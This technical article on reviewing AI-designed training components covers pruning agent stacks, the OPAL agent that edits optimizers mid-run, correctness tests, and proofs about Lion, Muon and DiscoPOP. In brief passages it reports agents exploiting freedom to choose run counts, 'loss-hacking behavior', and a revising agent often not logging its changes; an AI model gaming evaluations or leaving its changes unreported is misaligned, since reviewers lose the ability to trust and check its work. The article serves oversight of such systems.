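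Every part of such a stack affects the weights, so a dependency check can't remove any of it, and someone has to measure whether each part helps. Leave-one-out pruning does this by removing one part, retraining the model and comparing the number of steps. The part stays out if the result is no worse, and the test is then repeated on the next part.

Prime Intellect ran this procedure on all its main stacks. In the most thorough round, on Claude Code's final stack, the agent could also retune some settings after each removal. Removing harmful parts saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human entry, though some of that saving may have come from the retuning. Still, some of the removed code had at best been useless, and the agents had left it there through thousands of runs. They tended to add parts and rarely tried removing any. Only about 5% of the runs were spent on pruning,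 and Jordan reminded the agents to do it.

A leave-one-out result depends on what else is in the stack. Suppose two parts do the same job and either one alone would save 30 steps. Removing just one of them doesn't change the step count, so a reviewer who tests each removal separately could conclude that both are useless. Deleting both would then lose the 30-step saving. MuonEq and NorMuon, two tricks in this contest, could form such a pair, because MuonEq normalizes the momentum before Muon's orthogonalization step and NorMuon normalizes it afterwards. Removing parts one after another, with a new baseline each time, avoids this mistake, but the result can then depend on the order. Testing every combination of ten parts would take 1,024 stacks.

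The final stacks are weak evidence of this dependence. Codex's stack still uses Soft-Muon and a light version of NorMuon after pruning, while Claude Code's has both switched off. But the two rounds of pruning were not equally thorough, which could also explain the difference.

Small effects take many runs to measure because the results are noisy. In a later study, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 in final loss between identical runs. Pruning a ten-part stack at eight runs per part takes at least 80 runs, which is feasible for a model this small but not for a large one. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs in advance because earlier agents had exploited their freedom to choose it, so a reviewer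 should check how many runs each entry in a pruning table is based on.

### An optimizer that changes during training

Even a tangled stack is written before the training run begins. In OPAL, a system described in *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model monitors a single training run and rewrites the optimizer as the run goes on, so the optimizer's code isn't final beforehand. The main experiments used Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model.

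The agent controls updater.py, which contains the update rule and runs at every step, and analysis.py, which takes measurements the agent chooses, such as the size of the gradients in each part of the network or whether successive gradients point in opposite directions. At regular intervals the agent reads these measurements and can edit either file. It has no memory of earlier runs. Training can continue while the agent makes a decision, but its edits then take effect later. These runs took 1% to 14% longer than runs without an agent. For one image generator, about 100 decisions cost $6.42, on top of roughly $510 of computing.

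OPAL did best where nobody had tuned a recipe for the task. That image generator's FID, an image-quality score for which lower is better, was 1.83 with OPAL and 2.18 with the official recipe. On a small language model for Amharic, OPAL started from the official recipe and reduced the test score from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence (lower is better). But the official learning rate was far too low, and plain AdamW with a rate 20 times higher reached 80.89 without an agent. Starting from that better recipe, OPAL reached 80.73, a lead of 0.2%.

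Bai and colleagues ran most experiments once and a few three times. The larger gains, like the one in FID, are probably real, but one run isn't enough to tell whether a 0.2% difference is real. Single runs also can't show which edits helped, and the researchers attribute their results only to complete runs.

Some of the edits go well beyond what people expect of an optimizer. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered the model's accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent then wrote a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones, and after some tuning, the fourth stretch did not lower accuracy. The defense is impressive, but it means that the optimizer now also filters the training data. The gate could hold back sound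 data that the model finds difficult, and a reviewer who approved the original optimizer would not have seen this code.

The agent also makes mistakes that last. At step 1,600 of the image-generator run, it added a guard that slows training when gradients are unusually large. It did not find out until step 18,400 that one noisy layer had caused nearly all the slowdowns. In another run, the agent wrote that its previous explanation had been wrong and raised every learning rate to 1.5 times the official value.

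The last two examples come from logs that Bai and colleagues published, and these logs are the natural thing to review. They cover four runs. The agent made between five and 16 edits in each run, though it had up to 200 chances to make one, and the last edit came between 19% and 62% of the way through training. Once a run is over, the successive versions of the code and the steps at which they took effect together form one long, fixed optimizer. A reviewer can read that program, replay it without the agent, and leave out one edit at a time, but only after the model has been trained.

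A reviewer can also check edits during the run. In the Amharic experiments, edits typically took effect 65 steps after the agent had seen the data they were based on, and Bai and colleagues expect such delays to matter little. An automatic check could run during that delay, and a person could pause the run for a closer look. The reviewer can also decide beforehand what the agent may change. For an experiment with wrong labels, Bai and colleagues changed the network to prevent what they call "loss-hacking behavior". doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent with much wider permissions. It can change the data, the training objective and the network's architecture as well as the update rule, so a log of optimizer edits would miss most of what it can do.

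Another option is to let the agent make one edit, then review the result and freeze it. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) tested how much performance this loses, using a system that resembles OPAL but carries over instructions, written advice and a library of code from earlier runs. Each optimizer's score was its gain over the task's standard recipe, measured in standard deviations. On the three tasks used to develop the system, replaying only the agent's first edit scored 14.6, and the full agent with 20 decisions scored 14.3. On three new machine-learning tasks, the frozen edit scored 6.8 and the full agent 8.2. Freezing therefore lost nothing noticeable on the development tasks but lost some of the gain on the new ones. On one new task, a small text model, the frozen edit did worse than the standard recipe.

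The advice and the library exist before a run starts, so a reviewer can read them in advance. This isn't enough, because agents can adapt the library code to each task. Used unedited, the library's optimizer brought an image classifier to only 35% accuracy, against 56% with the standard recipe. RSI-Opt briefly tests each new optimizer and rolls it back if it crashes, but that test wouldn't catch one that trains badly without crashing. A separate agent revises the advice and the library between runs, and is told to log every change and the evidence for it. In nine of 20 revisions, including the one that produced the version Lu, Sun and Lin selected, it ran out of time or tool calls before writing the entry. A reviewer can still compare the files before and after such a revision, but has to infer the reasons for the changes from the code.

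## Checking that the code computes its formula

After identifying which lines of code matter, the reviewer next checks whether they compute the stated formula, a question that has a right answer.

Checking that the code computes its formula resembles checking a kernel, the low-level code that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. AI systems already write parts of the kernels used in real training runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its coding agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The agent also made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, up to 32.5% faster. Engineers could compare each new FlashAttention candidate with the original code on random inputs. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes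 a search that includes this kind of comparison in the score, so each candidate has to match a fixed PyTorch reference as well as run fast.

A new optimizer should change the trained model, unlike a faster kernel, which should leave it unchanged apart from rounding. The model that the old optimizer produced therefore can't serve as a reference for checking the code, and no other reference model exists. But the formula determines one correct set of new weights at each step, given the current weights, gradients, stored averages and settings.

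### Single steps by hand

The simplest test is to work out one step by hand and compare it with the code's output. A test for Lion could use a weight of 0.5, a stored momentum of 0.02 and a new gradient of −0.2, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

- The first average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.002, and its sign is −1.
- The update is 0.001 × (−1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = −0.00095.
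- The new weight is 0.5 + 0.00095 = 0.50095.
- The new momentum is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.0178.

The inputs need to be chosen carefully because the sign function hides most mistakes. With a gradient of +0.2, nearly any faulty version would also get a sign of +1. With −0.2, code that wrongly uses β₂ in the first average gets +0.0178 and moves the weight the wrong way, to 0.49895. Code that updates the momentum before taking the sign still gets −1, so this test would miss that mistake. A gradient of −0.17 would reveal it, because the correct average is +0.001 and the faulty code gets −0.00071. Listing the likely mistakes first therefore helps in choosing inputs for which they change the answer.

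### A second implementation

To test thousands of values, a reviewer needs a second implementation, written from the formula in plain code that uses 64-bit arithmetic. Both versions start with the same weights and receive the same gradients for a few hundred steps. Their results should agree to within rounding error.

Amazon does something similar in Plumbline, its system for validating language-model training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer check that takes the gradients from the training software, recomputes the weight updates in 64-bit arithmetic and compares the results. The comparison needs some tolerance for rounding, but that tolerance can hide a real fault. Plumbline therefore also plants a fault in a copy of the check's input, and the check passes only if it catches that fault.

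The comparison should include stopping and restarting a run. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the optimizer did not restore its step count after a restart. AdamW, for example, needs this count for its start-up correction. The loss after the restart differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

The second implementation has to be independent, because two versions that call the same helper function or were written by the same language model can share a mistake. The formula also has to come from somewhere other than the code. If someone derives it from the program that the search produced, agreement only shows that the derivation was correct. Searches that use language models usually produce a description of what each candidate is meant to be, which helps reviewers find a separate formula. The reversed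 label-smoothing loss that passed DiscoPOP's unit tests would have failed a comparison with the textbook formula.

### Gradient checks

A loss function needs another test, because training uses its gradient. PyTorch normally derives the gradient from the code automatically, but programmers sometimes write it by hand for speed. PyTorch's documentation gives a standard check, which moves the input x up and down by a small amount ε and measures the slope:

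slope ≈ [f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)] / 2ε

Take the DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)), with β = 0.1, ρ = 5 and ε = 0.01.

- At ρ = 5.01 the loss is 0.47369956.
- At ρ = 4.99 it is 0.47445464.
- The difference is −0.00075508, and dividing by 0.02 gives −0.037754.
- The formula for the gradient, −β/(1 + exp(βρ)), also gives −0.037754.

If a programmer left β out of the handwritten gradient, the code would return −0.378 and fail the check. A training run with AdamW would probably still look normal, because AdamW cancels a constant factor that multiplies all the gradients.

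A gradient check compares the gradient with the loss as coded, so it can't find a mistake in the loss itself. If the code swaps the chosen and rejected answers, the loss and its gradient are wrong in the same way and the check passes. The check therefore doesn't replace the comparison with a second implementation.

The gradient check also needs high precision. PyTorch's checker has a default step of 10⁻⁶, which suits 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two losses in the example would differ by only two or three of the smallest increments the format can represent. The measured slope would be about −0.030 or −0.045, and a correct gradient would fail the check.

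### Extreme values and low precision

Code that works on ordinary inputs can fail on extreme ones. A direct 32-bit implementation of the DPO loss returns infinity once βρ falls below about −89, because the exponential is too large for the format. The correct loss at that point is about 89. Tests of optimizers should include very large and very small gradients, as well as gradients of exactly zero, which broke Lion's raw program.

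Even correct source code can give wrong results after compilation. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 116 bugs that made PyTorch's compiler produce wrong output without an error message. Extreme values triggered some of them. The most common type, 21.6% of the bugs, involved operations that overwrite stored values, which is how optimizers usually update weights. One compiler bug stopped a training run of the language model OLMo from converging. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the study's benchmark. A reviewer should therefore test the compiled version too.

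Low precision can also prevent an optimizer from updating weights, even when its code matches its formula. Many training runs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.000005, AdamW typically changes a weight by at most about 0.000005, so a weight near 0.02 rounds back to its old value. Only weights smaller than about 0.002 would change. Wen and colleagues found this fault in training at that learning rate. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not, and the loss looked normal.

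### One device and many

Large training runs divide the model and the data among many chips, and the optimizer has to give the same result as it would on one. This is fairly easy for Lion, whose formula treats each weight separately, but Muon's formula needs the whole momentum matrix. Suppose that matrix has two identical rows of length 1. Exact orthogonalization of the whole matrix gives each row a length of 0.71. If two chips hold one row each and apply the correct formula to that row alone, both rows keep a length of 1, so the step is 41% too large.

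A fault of this general kind affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the optimizer code, which clipped the gradients of certain layers on only the first GPU. Every GPU in a group should have held identical copies of those layers, but they slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice the fault. In a small reproduction, merging the copies raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

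TTrace (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for finding such faults before a long run. It trains a small version of the model for one step on a single trusted device and for one step on many, with the same starting weights and data. It then compares the intermediate results layer by layer, along with the gradients and the updated weights. To measure how much difference rounding alone can cause, it reruns the single-device version with tiny random changes to the input. In the two bugs the paper examines closely, the errors were around 100 times the size of a rounding error.

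TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced and found three new ones. Two of the known bugs corrupted the weight update. One bug took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to produce a 3% gap in the loss curve, but TTrace found it in 54 seconds. TTrace can still miss faults that appear only at full size or after many steps.

### Faults that reading and loss curves miss

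All of these tests would be unnecessary if careful reading or a look at the loss curve found the same faults. The best evidence that they don't comes from Plumbline. In September and October 2026, Amazon used it to check five newly released models on three training frameworks. It found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent errors, meaning that training continued with no crash and a falling loss. Wen and colleagues recorded which part of the process found each problem first:

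| First found by | Problems | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one part of training with a trusted reference | 36 | 29 |
| Running the whole recipe | 21 | 1 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |

At least 16 of the 32 silent errors were in runs that passed the whole-run checks, so those checks would have missed them even if they had been run first. The figures may understate what reading the code can find, because an AI agent noticed the problems in the last row while setting up the other checks, and a dedicated review might have found more. Reading was also very useful after a test had failed, when 50 of the 61 diagnoses were traced as far as the code.

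A falling loss can be weak evidence that code is correct. The agent found that the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some matrices. Because these matrices were square, checking their shapes could not detect the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed.

Most of Plumbline's problems were outside the optimizer. Seven involved lost or misapplied updates, and four of those were silent. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of BLOOM's fault. Of the 88 silent errors they collected, 32% came from users' own code, 32% from the training framework, and most of the rest from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. Reading a new component line by line can't find an error in the software that runs it, and can miss a mistake in how other code calls the component. In a talk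 on the same work, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues mention BloombergGPT, whose training applied weight decay to every parameter by mistake.

The tool TrainCheck looks for silent errors while training runs. It first infers rules from training programs that are known to work, for example that an optimizer step changes the weights, or that certain layers stay identical across GPUs. It then checks those rules during the new run. In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck caught 18 within one training step. Monitors of measures such as loss and accuracy caught two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely, and a tool that checks array shapes caught one. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs.

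To save time and storage, TrainCheck records a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values. The fingerprints can show that the weights changed, or that two copies differ, but not whether the weights changed by the right amount. TrainCheck would probably miss a wrong β₂ in a new optimizer, so a reviewer still needs the second implementation.

Detection rates also depend heavily on where the faults come from. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes 18 quick checks that need only a model and one batch of data. One tests whether a single optimizer step changes every weight it should. The checks caught 78% of the faults Gwardys planted in 191 models they had not been tuned on. But only three of 28 real bugs from Stack Overflow, and three of 18 from TrainCheck's collection, were of a kind they could detect. A high score on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a tool will catch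 real ones.

### What a pass establishes

A component that passes these tests computes its formula correctly for the inputs, software and precision tested, but the surrounding code can still give it the wrong inputs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Wen and colleagues found that the loss skipped the end-of-reply token, so training did not teach the model when to stop. This can happen even when the cross-entropy code is correct, and a correct penalty can likewise be applied to the wrong text.

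The tests also don't show whether the formula is good. The version of Lion with a single momentum constant would pass all of them, even though it lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' image classifiers by about a percentage point.

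## What can be proved about an optimizer from its text

A reviewer who trusts the implementation can study the formula on its own, without training anything. Lion is a good case because it is so short. Rewritten for one weight w, with a new gradient g and a stored momentum m, the published program is:

```
s ← sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)
w ← w − η(s + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g
```

Four properties follow from these lines by basic algebra. They hold for any network, loss function and data, because the derivations don't depend on where g comes from.

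### Four properties of Lion

Before weight decay, Lion moves each weight by η, however large its gradient is, because the sign s is +1 or −1 (or 0 in the rare case that the average is exactly zero). AdamW can move a weight further. Suppose a weight's gradients have been zero for a long time and one batch then gives it a gradient g. With the usual constants, AdamW's two averages become 0.1g and 0.001g², and the weight moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 learning rates. But AdamW's steps shrink when successive gradients partly cancel. Lion's steps don't, so near a solution its weights keep jittering by about η until the schedule lowers the learning rate.

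Under Lion, multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the path the weights follow. If the constant is 7, every gradient is seven times larger, and so is m, because it starts at zero. The average inside the sign function is then seven times larger too, but its sign is the same. AdamW has this property only approximately, because of ε. Weakening a training stage under Lion requires lowering the learning rate or shortening the stage, because scaling down the loss has no such effect. This holds only if the constant applies to the whole loss for the whole run. Doubling one penalty inside the loss or rescaling only some batches changes the training.

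Lion doesn't need AdamW's second stored average, because Lion uses only the sign of its update, and AdamW uses the second average only to divide the first by a positive number, which can't change the sign. Leaving it out saves 15 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7.5 billion weights and 16-bit averages. Lion also has no start-up correction, so a restart that loses the optimizer's step count, like the one Amazon found with GLM-5.3-Flash, would not affect its update rule.

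Weight decay draws every weight into the range from −1/λ to 1/λ. The second line of the code rearranges to w_next = (1 − ηλ)w − ηs. Since s is never larger than 1 in size, and ηλ is below 1 in any sensible run,

|w_next| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|w| + η

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

|w_next| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(|w| − 1/λ)

A weight inside the range therefore can't leave it. If a weight is outside, its distance from the range shrinks by at least the fraction ηλ at every step. Suppose η = 0.0001, λ = 1 and a weight starts at 3, which is 2 above the limit. After 10,000 steps the weight is at most 1 + 2 × 0.9999^10,000, or about 1.74. After 50,000 steps it is at most about 1.01. The weight falls this slowly only if the rest of the update, apart from weight decay, pushes it outward at every step.

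Two details of the code can change this result. Under Loshchilov and Hutter's convention, which doesn't multiply λ by the base learning rate, the same derivation gives a limit of η/λ. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.001 instead of 10. The derivation also assumes exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, the steps in the example would be too small to change the weight, which would stay at 3.

### How the limit came to light

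Google's researchers published Lion in February 2023 and discussed its equal steps and its need for stronger weight decay. Eight months later, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023), by Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, revealed that Lion also limits the weights, minimizing the loss under the condition that no weight is larger than 1/λ in size. Nobody had specified this limit, which was about 2.2 in the raw program from Google's search, where λ = 0.46.

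Chen, Liu and colleagues find it surprising that a random search produced an algorithm with such a clean theory. The limit on the weights is less surprising, because it needs only steps of bounded size and AdamW's form of weight decay, and the search started from AdamW. It was harder to prove that Lion also makes progress on the loss once the weights are within that limit.

The difficulty is that the loss doesn't fall at every step. Momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while, just as a ball rolling around in a bowl keeps climbing the sides. For the ball, a physicist would track the total energy, height plus motion, which friction can only reduce. A Lyapunov function is a quantity of this kind. It depends only on the current state, never rises as the system runs, and can't fall below some floor, so it has to level off. In the notation above, the one for Lion is

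H = loss + c · Σ(|m| + λwm)

The sum runs over all weights, and c is a positive constant that depends on the momentum and decay settings. Each term is at least zero because λw lies between −1 and 1. A term is zero if the momentum is zero, or if the weight is at its limit and the momentum is pushing it outward. Whenever the loss rises, the rest of H must fall by at least as much.

Chen, Liu and colleagues say they found H by working backwards from two inequalities, with some guesswork, and still have no physical picture of it. The result is exact only for infinitely small steps. At a real learning rate, H can rise a little, and the guarantee holds only up to an error proportional to the learning rate. This fits the jitter caused by Lion's equal-sized steps.

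The experiments in the same paper agree with the theory. With λ = 10, nearly all the weights of a small image classifier were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps, whereas they kept growing with λ = 0. Larger values of λ made training converge faster, but above λ = 0.56, which corresponds to a limit of about 1.8, the final training loss began to rise. Weight decay in Lion therefore speeds up the early phase of training and, if the limit is tight enough to exclude the best solution, also changes where training ends.

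### Runs that never reach the limit

That analysis covers exact gradients. Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, added the noise that comes from random batches and worked out how fast Lion converges. They measured the remaining slope of the loss, which is zero when no small change within the allowed range would lower the loss at a steady rate. For a model with d weights, the average slope over a run of K steps is at most a constant times

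√d / K^(1/4)

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. Plain gradient descent has the same dependence on K, and a known lower bound rules out a better one in general under the same assumptions.

Dong and colleagues also proved that some runs never reach the limit. Suppose ηλK is at most ½ and every weight starts within half the limit, and so at least 1/(2λ) away from it. Each step removes at most a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance, so K steps remove at most half of the starting distance, and no weight gets past three quarters of the limit. In such a run, Lion minimizes the original loss at the same rate as before.

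*Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) proves the same rate but requires that no starting weight be larger than the learning rate η. At a learning rate of 0.0001, typical starting weights of around 0.02 are 200 times too large, so only the theorem by Dong and colleagues applies to an ordinary language model.

Whether the limit matters therefore depends on the run as well as the code. Chen and colleagues give the settings for three kinds of training:

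| Run | η | λ | Steps K | ηλK | Limit 1/λ | Farthest a weight can get from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT-B/16) | 0.0001 | 10 | about 94,000 | 94 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image generator | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 440,000 | 1.3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Language model, 7.5 billion weights | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.5 |

The last column follows from the inequality for |w_next|, assuming a weight starts at zero and always moves in the same direction at the highest learning rate. For the image generator, 440,000 is the number of steps Lion took to match AdamW's final score on the largest images. In the language model, no weight that starts near zero could get a tenth of the way to the limit. In the classifier, a weight could cover 95% of the distance in 3,000 steps at the full learning rate, so the limit may well shape the trained model. The derivation can't show how many weights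 end up near the limit, but a reviewer can count them in the trained model.

The tight limit in the classifier comes partly from the usual way of switching optimizers. Chen and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than AdamW's and a λ ten times higher. This leaves the decay per step, ηλ, unchanged but makes 1/λ ten times smaller. A reviewer who checks only ηλ would miss this.

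### A one-line change to the problem

Cautious weight decay is a small modification that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) designed to work with almost any optimizer. For Lion, it changes the second line of the code:

```
w ← w − η(s + λw)                  ordinary
w ← w − η(s + λw · [s·w ≥ 0])      cautious
```

The bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If s and w have the same sign, the step moves the weight toward zero, and the decay adds to that movement. If the signs differ, the step moves the weight away from zero, and the decay is zero.

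The change removes the limit, even though it looks like a small adjustment. For example, consider a single weight that starts at 0, with loss (w − 1.5)² and λ = 1. Under ordinary Lion, the weight climbs to 1 and stops because s = −1 and λw = 1 cancel, which leaves the loss at 0.25. The cautious version applies no decay while the weight is climbing, so the weight continues to 1.5 and the loss falls to about zero.

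Chen, Li and colleagues constructed Lyapunov functions for several optimizers with cautious decay, including Lion and Adam. They concluded that training approaches points where the slope of the original loss is zero. In large networks, these points usually form surfaces. In the theory, the weights then move along the surface toward smaller values until no weight can shrink further without another growing. Where they stop depends on the starting weights and on how the code divides the motion into steps.

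The condition is easy to get backwards. Chen, Li and colleagues correctly write it with ≥ in the general rule and with ≤ in their formula for Lion, because the momentum in that formula has the opposite sign. But if a programmer put the ≤ into the code above, the decay would act only on growing weights, which are the ones the limit holds back, so the limit would return. Both versions would train without an error message, and in a run like the language model in the table, the weights would be too far from the limit for anyone to notice the difference from their size.

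In experiments on language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, cautious decay generally gave a lower final validation loss than ordinary decay with AdamW, Lion and Muon. When the smallest models were trained with a range of values of λ, cautious decay also gave a lower loss at the value that was best for ordinary decay, so the gain doesn't come only from having less decay overall. The theorem doesn't predict this gain, because it describes where training ends up if it goes on long enough, and language-model runs normally stop well before that.

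### Muon's limit

The derivation for Lion carries over to Muon if one replaces the size of a weight with the largest stretch factor of a weight matrix, which mathematicians call its spectral norm. The largest stretch factor of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their largest stretch factors. Exact orthogonalization makes every stretch factor of the update equal to 1. If S is the largest stretch factor of the weight matrix, then

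S_next ≤ (1 − ηλ)S + η

This is the same inequality as before, so weight decay draws S down to 1/λ or less. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved this and showed that Muon with weight decay converges to a point where no small change within that limit lowers the loss to first order. In their illustration, the loss moves up and down, while the two Lyapunov functions they use, one for S above the limit and one for S within it, only fall.

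For the same λ, Muon's limit is stricter than Lion's. Any matrix that satisfies Muon's limit also satisfies Lion's, but a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix in which every entry is 1/λ satisfies only Lion's. Its stretch factor is 1,000/λ, a thousand times what Muon allows.

The theorem is about an idealized Muon, and the limit in real code can be very different. The Newton–Schulz iteration can leave stretch factors of about 1.1, which raises the limit by about 10%. Many implementations also multiply the update by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension, which is 12.8 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. This factor multiplies the step but not the decay, so a pure Muon run with that paper's code would have a limit of 12.8/λ, or about 14/λ with the approximation error. At λ = 0.1, the limit would be about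 140 instead of the theorem's 10.

### The limits of convergence proofs

Unlike the bounds on weights and stretch factors, the convergence theorems need assumptions about the loss. The most important assumption is smoothness, which puts a fixed cap L on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. A toy network with two weights in a row violates this. For the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the slope with respect to w₁ changes at a rate of 2w₂², which grows without limit as w₂ grows. Inside Lion's range, this rate is at most 2/λ². But networks that use the ReLU function have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no cap exists for them, even inside that range.

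The other main assumption is bounded noise, which can be checked by measurement. A few enormous gradient errors could make the variance infinite, so Bolatov and colleagues estimated a tail index for a language model with 124 million parameters. The variance is finite only if this index is above 2. The median was 46 with batches of 32 and 12 with batches of 2, and the lowest single value was 10.6, so the assumption looks safe, at least in that run.

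A theorem may also require settings that people rarely use. In the one by Dong and colleagues, a run 16 times longer needs a learning rate eight times lower and a β₂ closer to 1, for example 0.9975 instead of 0.99, but in practice people often leave β₂ unchanged. With Lion's default constants, part of the proof's bound on the error in the averaged gradient stays at 1.9σ however long the run is, where σ is the noise in a single batch. Calculating the noise in the average directly gives about 0.12σ, so this part of the bound is about 16 times too large. But even the smaller figure doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so the guarantee of ever smaller gradients doesn't apply to the default settings.

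The proofs are also a poor guide to choosing an optimizer. Lion and plain gradient descent have the same K^(1/4) in their bounds, but in an experiment by Dong and colleagues, a small GPT-2 model reached a log-perplexity of 3.28 with Lion and 7.89 with gradient descent after 50,000 steps. Some of that gap probably comes from gradient descent's very low learning rate, which they didn't tune on the language tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Their theory covers Lion and a family of variants that replace its sign function with other functions and so impose different limits on the weights. Lion was the best of those they tried on an image transformer and on GPT-2, but the order was reversed on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Bolatov and colleagues, whose optimizer alternates between Muon steps and Lion steps, state that their theory can't determine the ratio of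 the two learning rates, so they tuned it by experiment.

The theorems show only that training approaches some stationary point, where the slope is zero or the limit blocks further progress. That point could be a good solution, a poor one or a flat spot between solutions. The bound by Dong and colleagues is also an average over the run, so the last step, which produces the model people use, may not meet it.

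Two optimizers can both fit the training data perfectly and still produce models that predict differently on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, a and b. In the training data, b is always twice a, and the correct answer is a, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Lion and plain gradient descent both start with the weights at zero and use no weight decay. Lion moves both weights by equal steps and settles near w₁ = w₂ = 0.33. Gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because its gradient is twice as large, and ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. Both models have a training loss of about zero, but for a new input with a = 1 and b = 0, the first predicts 0.33 and the second 0.2. Working this out required the training data as well as the code, and was possible by hand only because the model has two weights.

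## What can be worked out about a loss function from its formula

A reviewer can learn more from the formula of a preference loss than from that of an optimizer. Most of the losses in DiscoPOP's search depend on a preference pair only through the log-ratio difference ρ, so a reviewer can plot each of these losses as a curve. The slope shows whether training on a pair pushes the model toward the chosen answer or the rejected one, and how strongly.

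With x = βρ, DiscoPOP's formula is

f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x), with τ = 0.05

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first part is the DPO loss and the second is an exponential loss. The sigmoid blends them, moving nearly all the weight from the first to the second as x increases from about −0.15 to 0.15.

### Three versions of the formula and one program

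Lu and colleagues print this formula four times, in three versions with different signs. The version above is their equation 5, and it also appears in their list of discovered losses. Equation 4, one line earlier, has σ − 1 where equation 5 has 1 − σ. The appendix has a third version, in which the exponential grows with x instead of shrinking.

Both variants would train a model to prefer rejected answers. In equation 4, the loss falls without limit as the model favors the rejected answer more strongly. In the appendix version, the loss is lowest at about ρ = −2 (for β = 0.05) and rises without limit as the model favors the chosen answer more strongly.

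Equation 5 is the correct version of the loss. It matches the code that GPT-4 wrote, which multiplies the DPO part by one minus the sigmoid and uses a shrinking exponential. It is also the only version that reproduces the local minimum of 0.785929 and the local maximum of 0.87829 that the paper reports.

The code still differs from equation 5 in that it computes the sigmoid of ρ rather than of βρ/τ. The two are equal when β = 0.05, the only value in the search, and Lu and colleagues used a corrected version when they later varied β. The correction also affects the most peculiar feature of this loss, its positive slope with respect to ρ at the start of training. In GPT-4's code, that slope is 0.077 − 0.75β, which is positive only if β is below about 0.1. In the corrected version it is 0.78β, which is positive at every β.

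### A first step in the wrong direction

The table gives the loss and its slope in x, with DPO's slope for comparison. The values of ρ assume β = 0.05.

| x | ρ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −5.0 | 0.829 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| −0.119 | −2.4 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | −0.50 |
| 0.072 | 1.4 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 0.239 | 4.8 | 0.786 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
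| 1 | 20 | 0.368 | −0.37 | −0.27 |

A reviewer can work out the slope at zero by hand. At x = 0, the DPO part is log 2 = 0.693 and the exponential part is 1, a difference of 0.307. As x increases, weight shifts from the DPO part to the exponential part at a rate of 0.25/0.05 = 5, which contributes 5 × 0.307 = 1.53 to the slope. The two parts are also falling, at rates of 0.5 and 1, and with half the weight on each they contribute −0.75. The total slope is +0.78.

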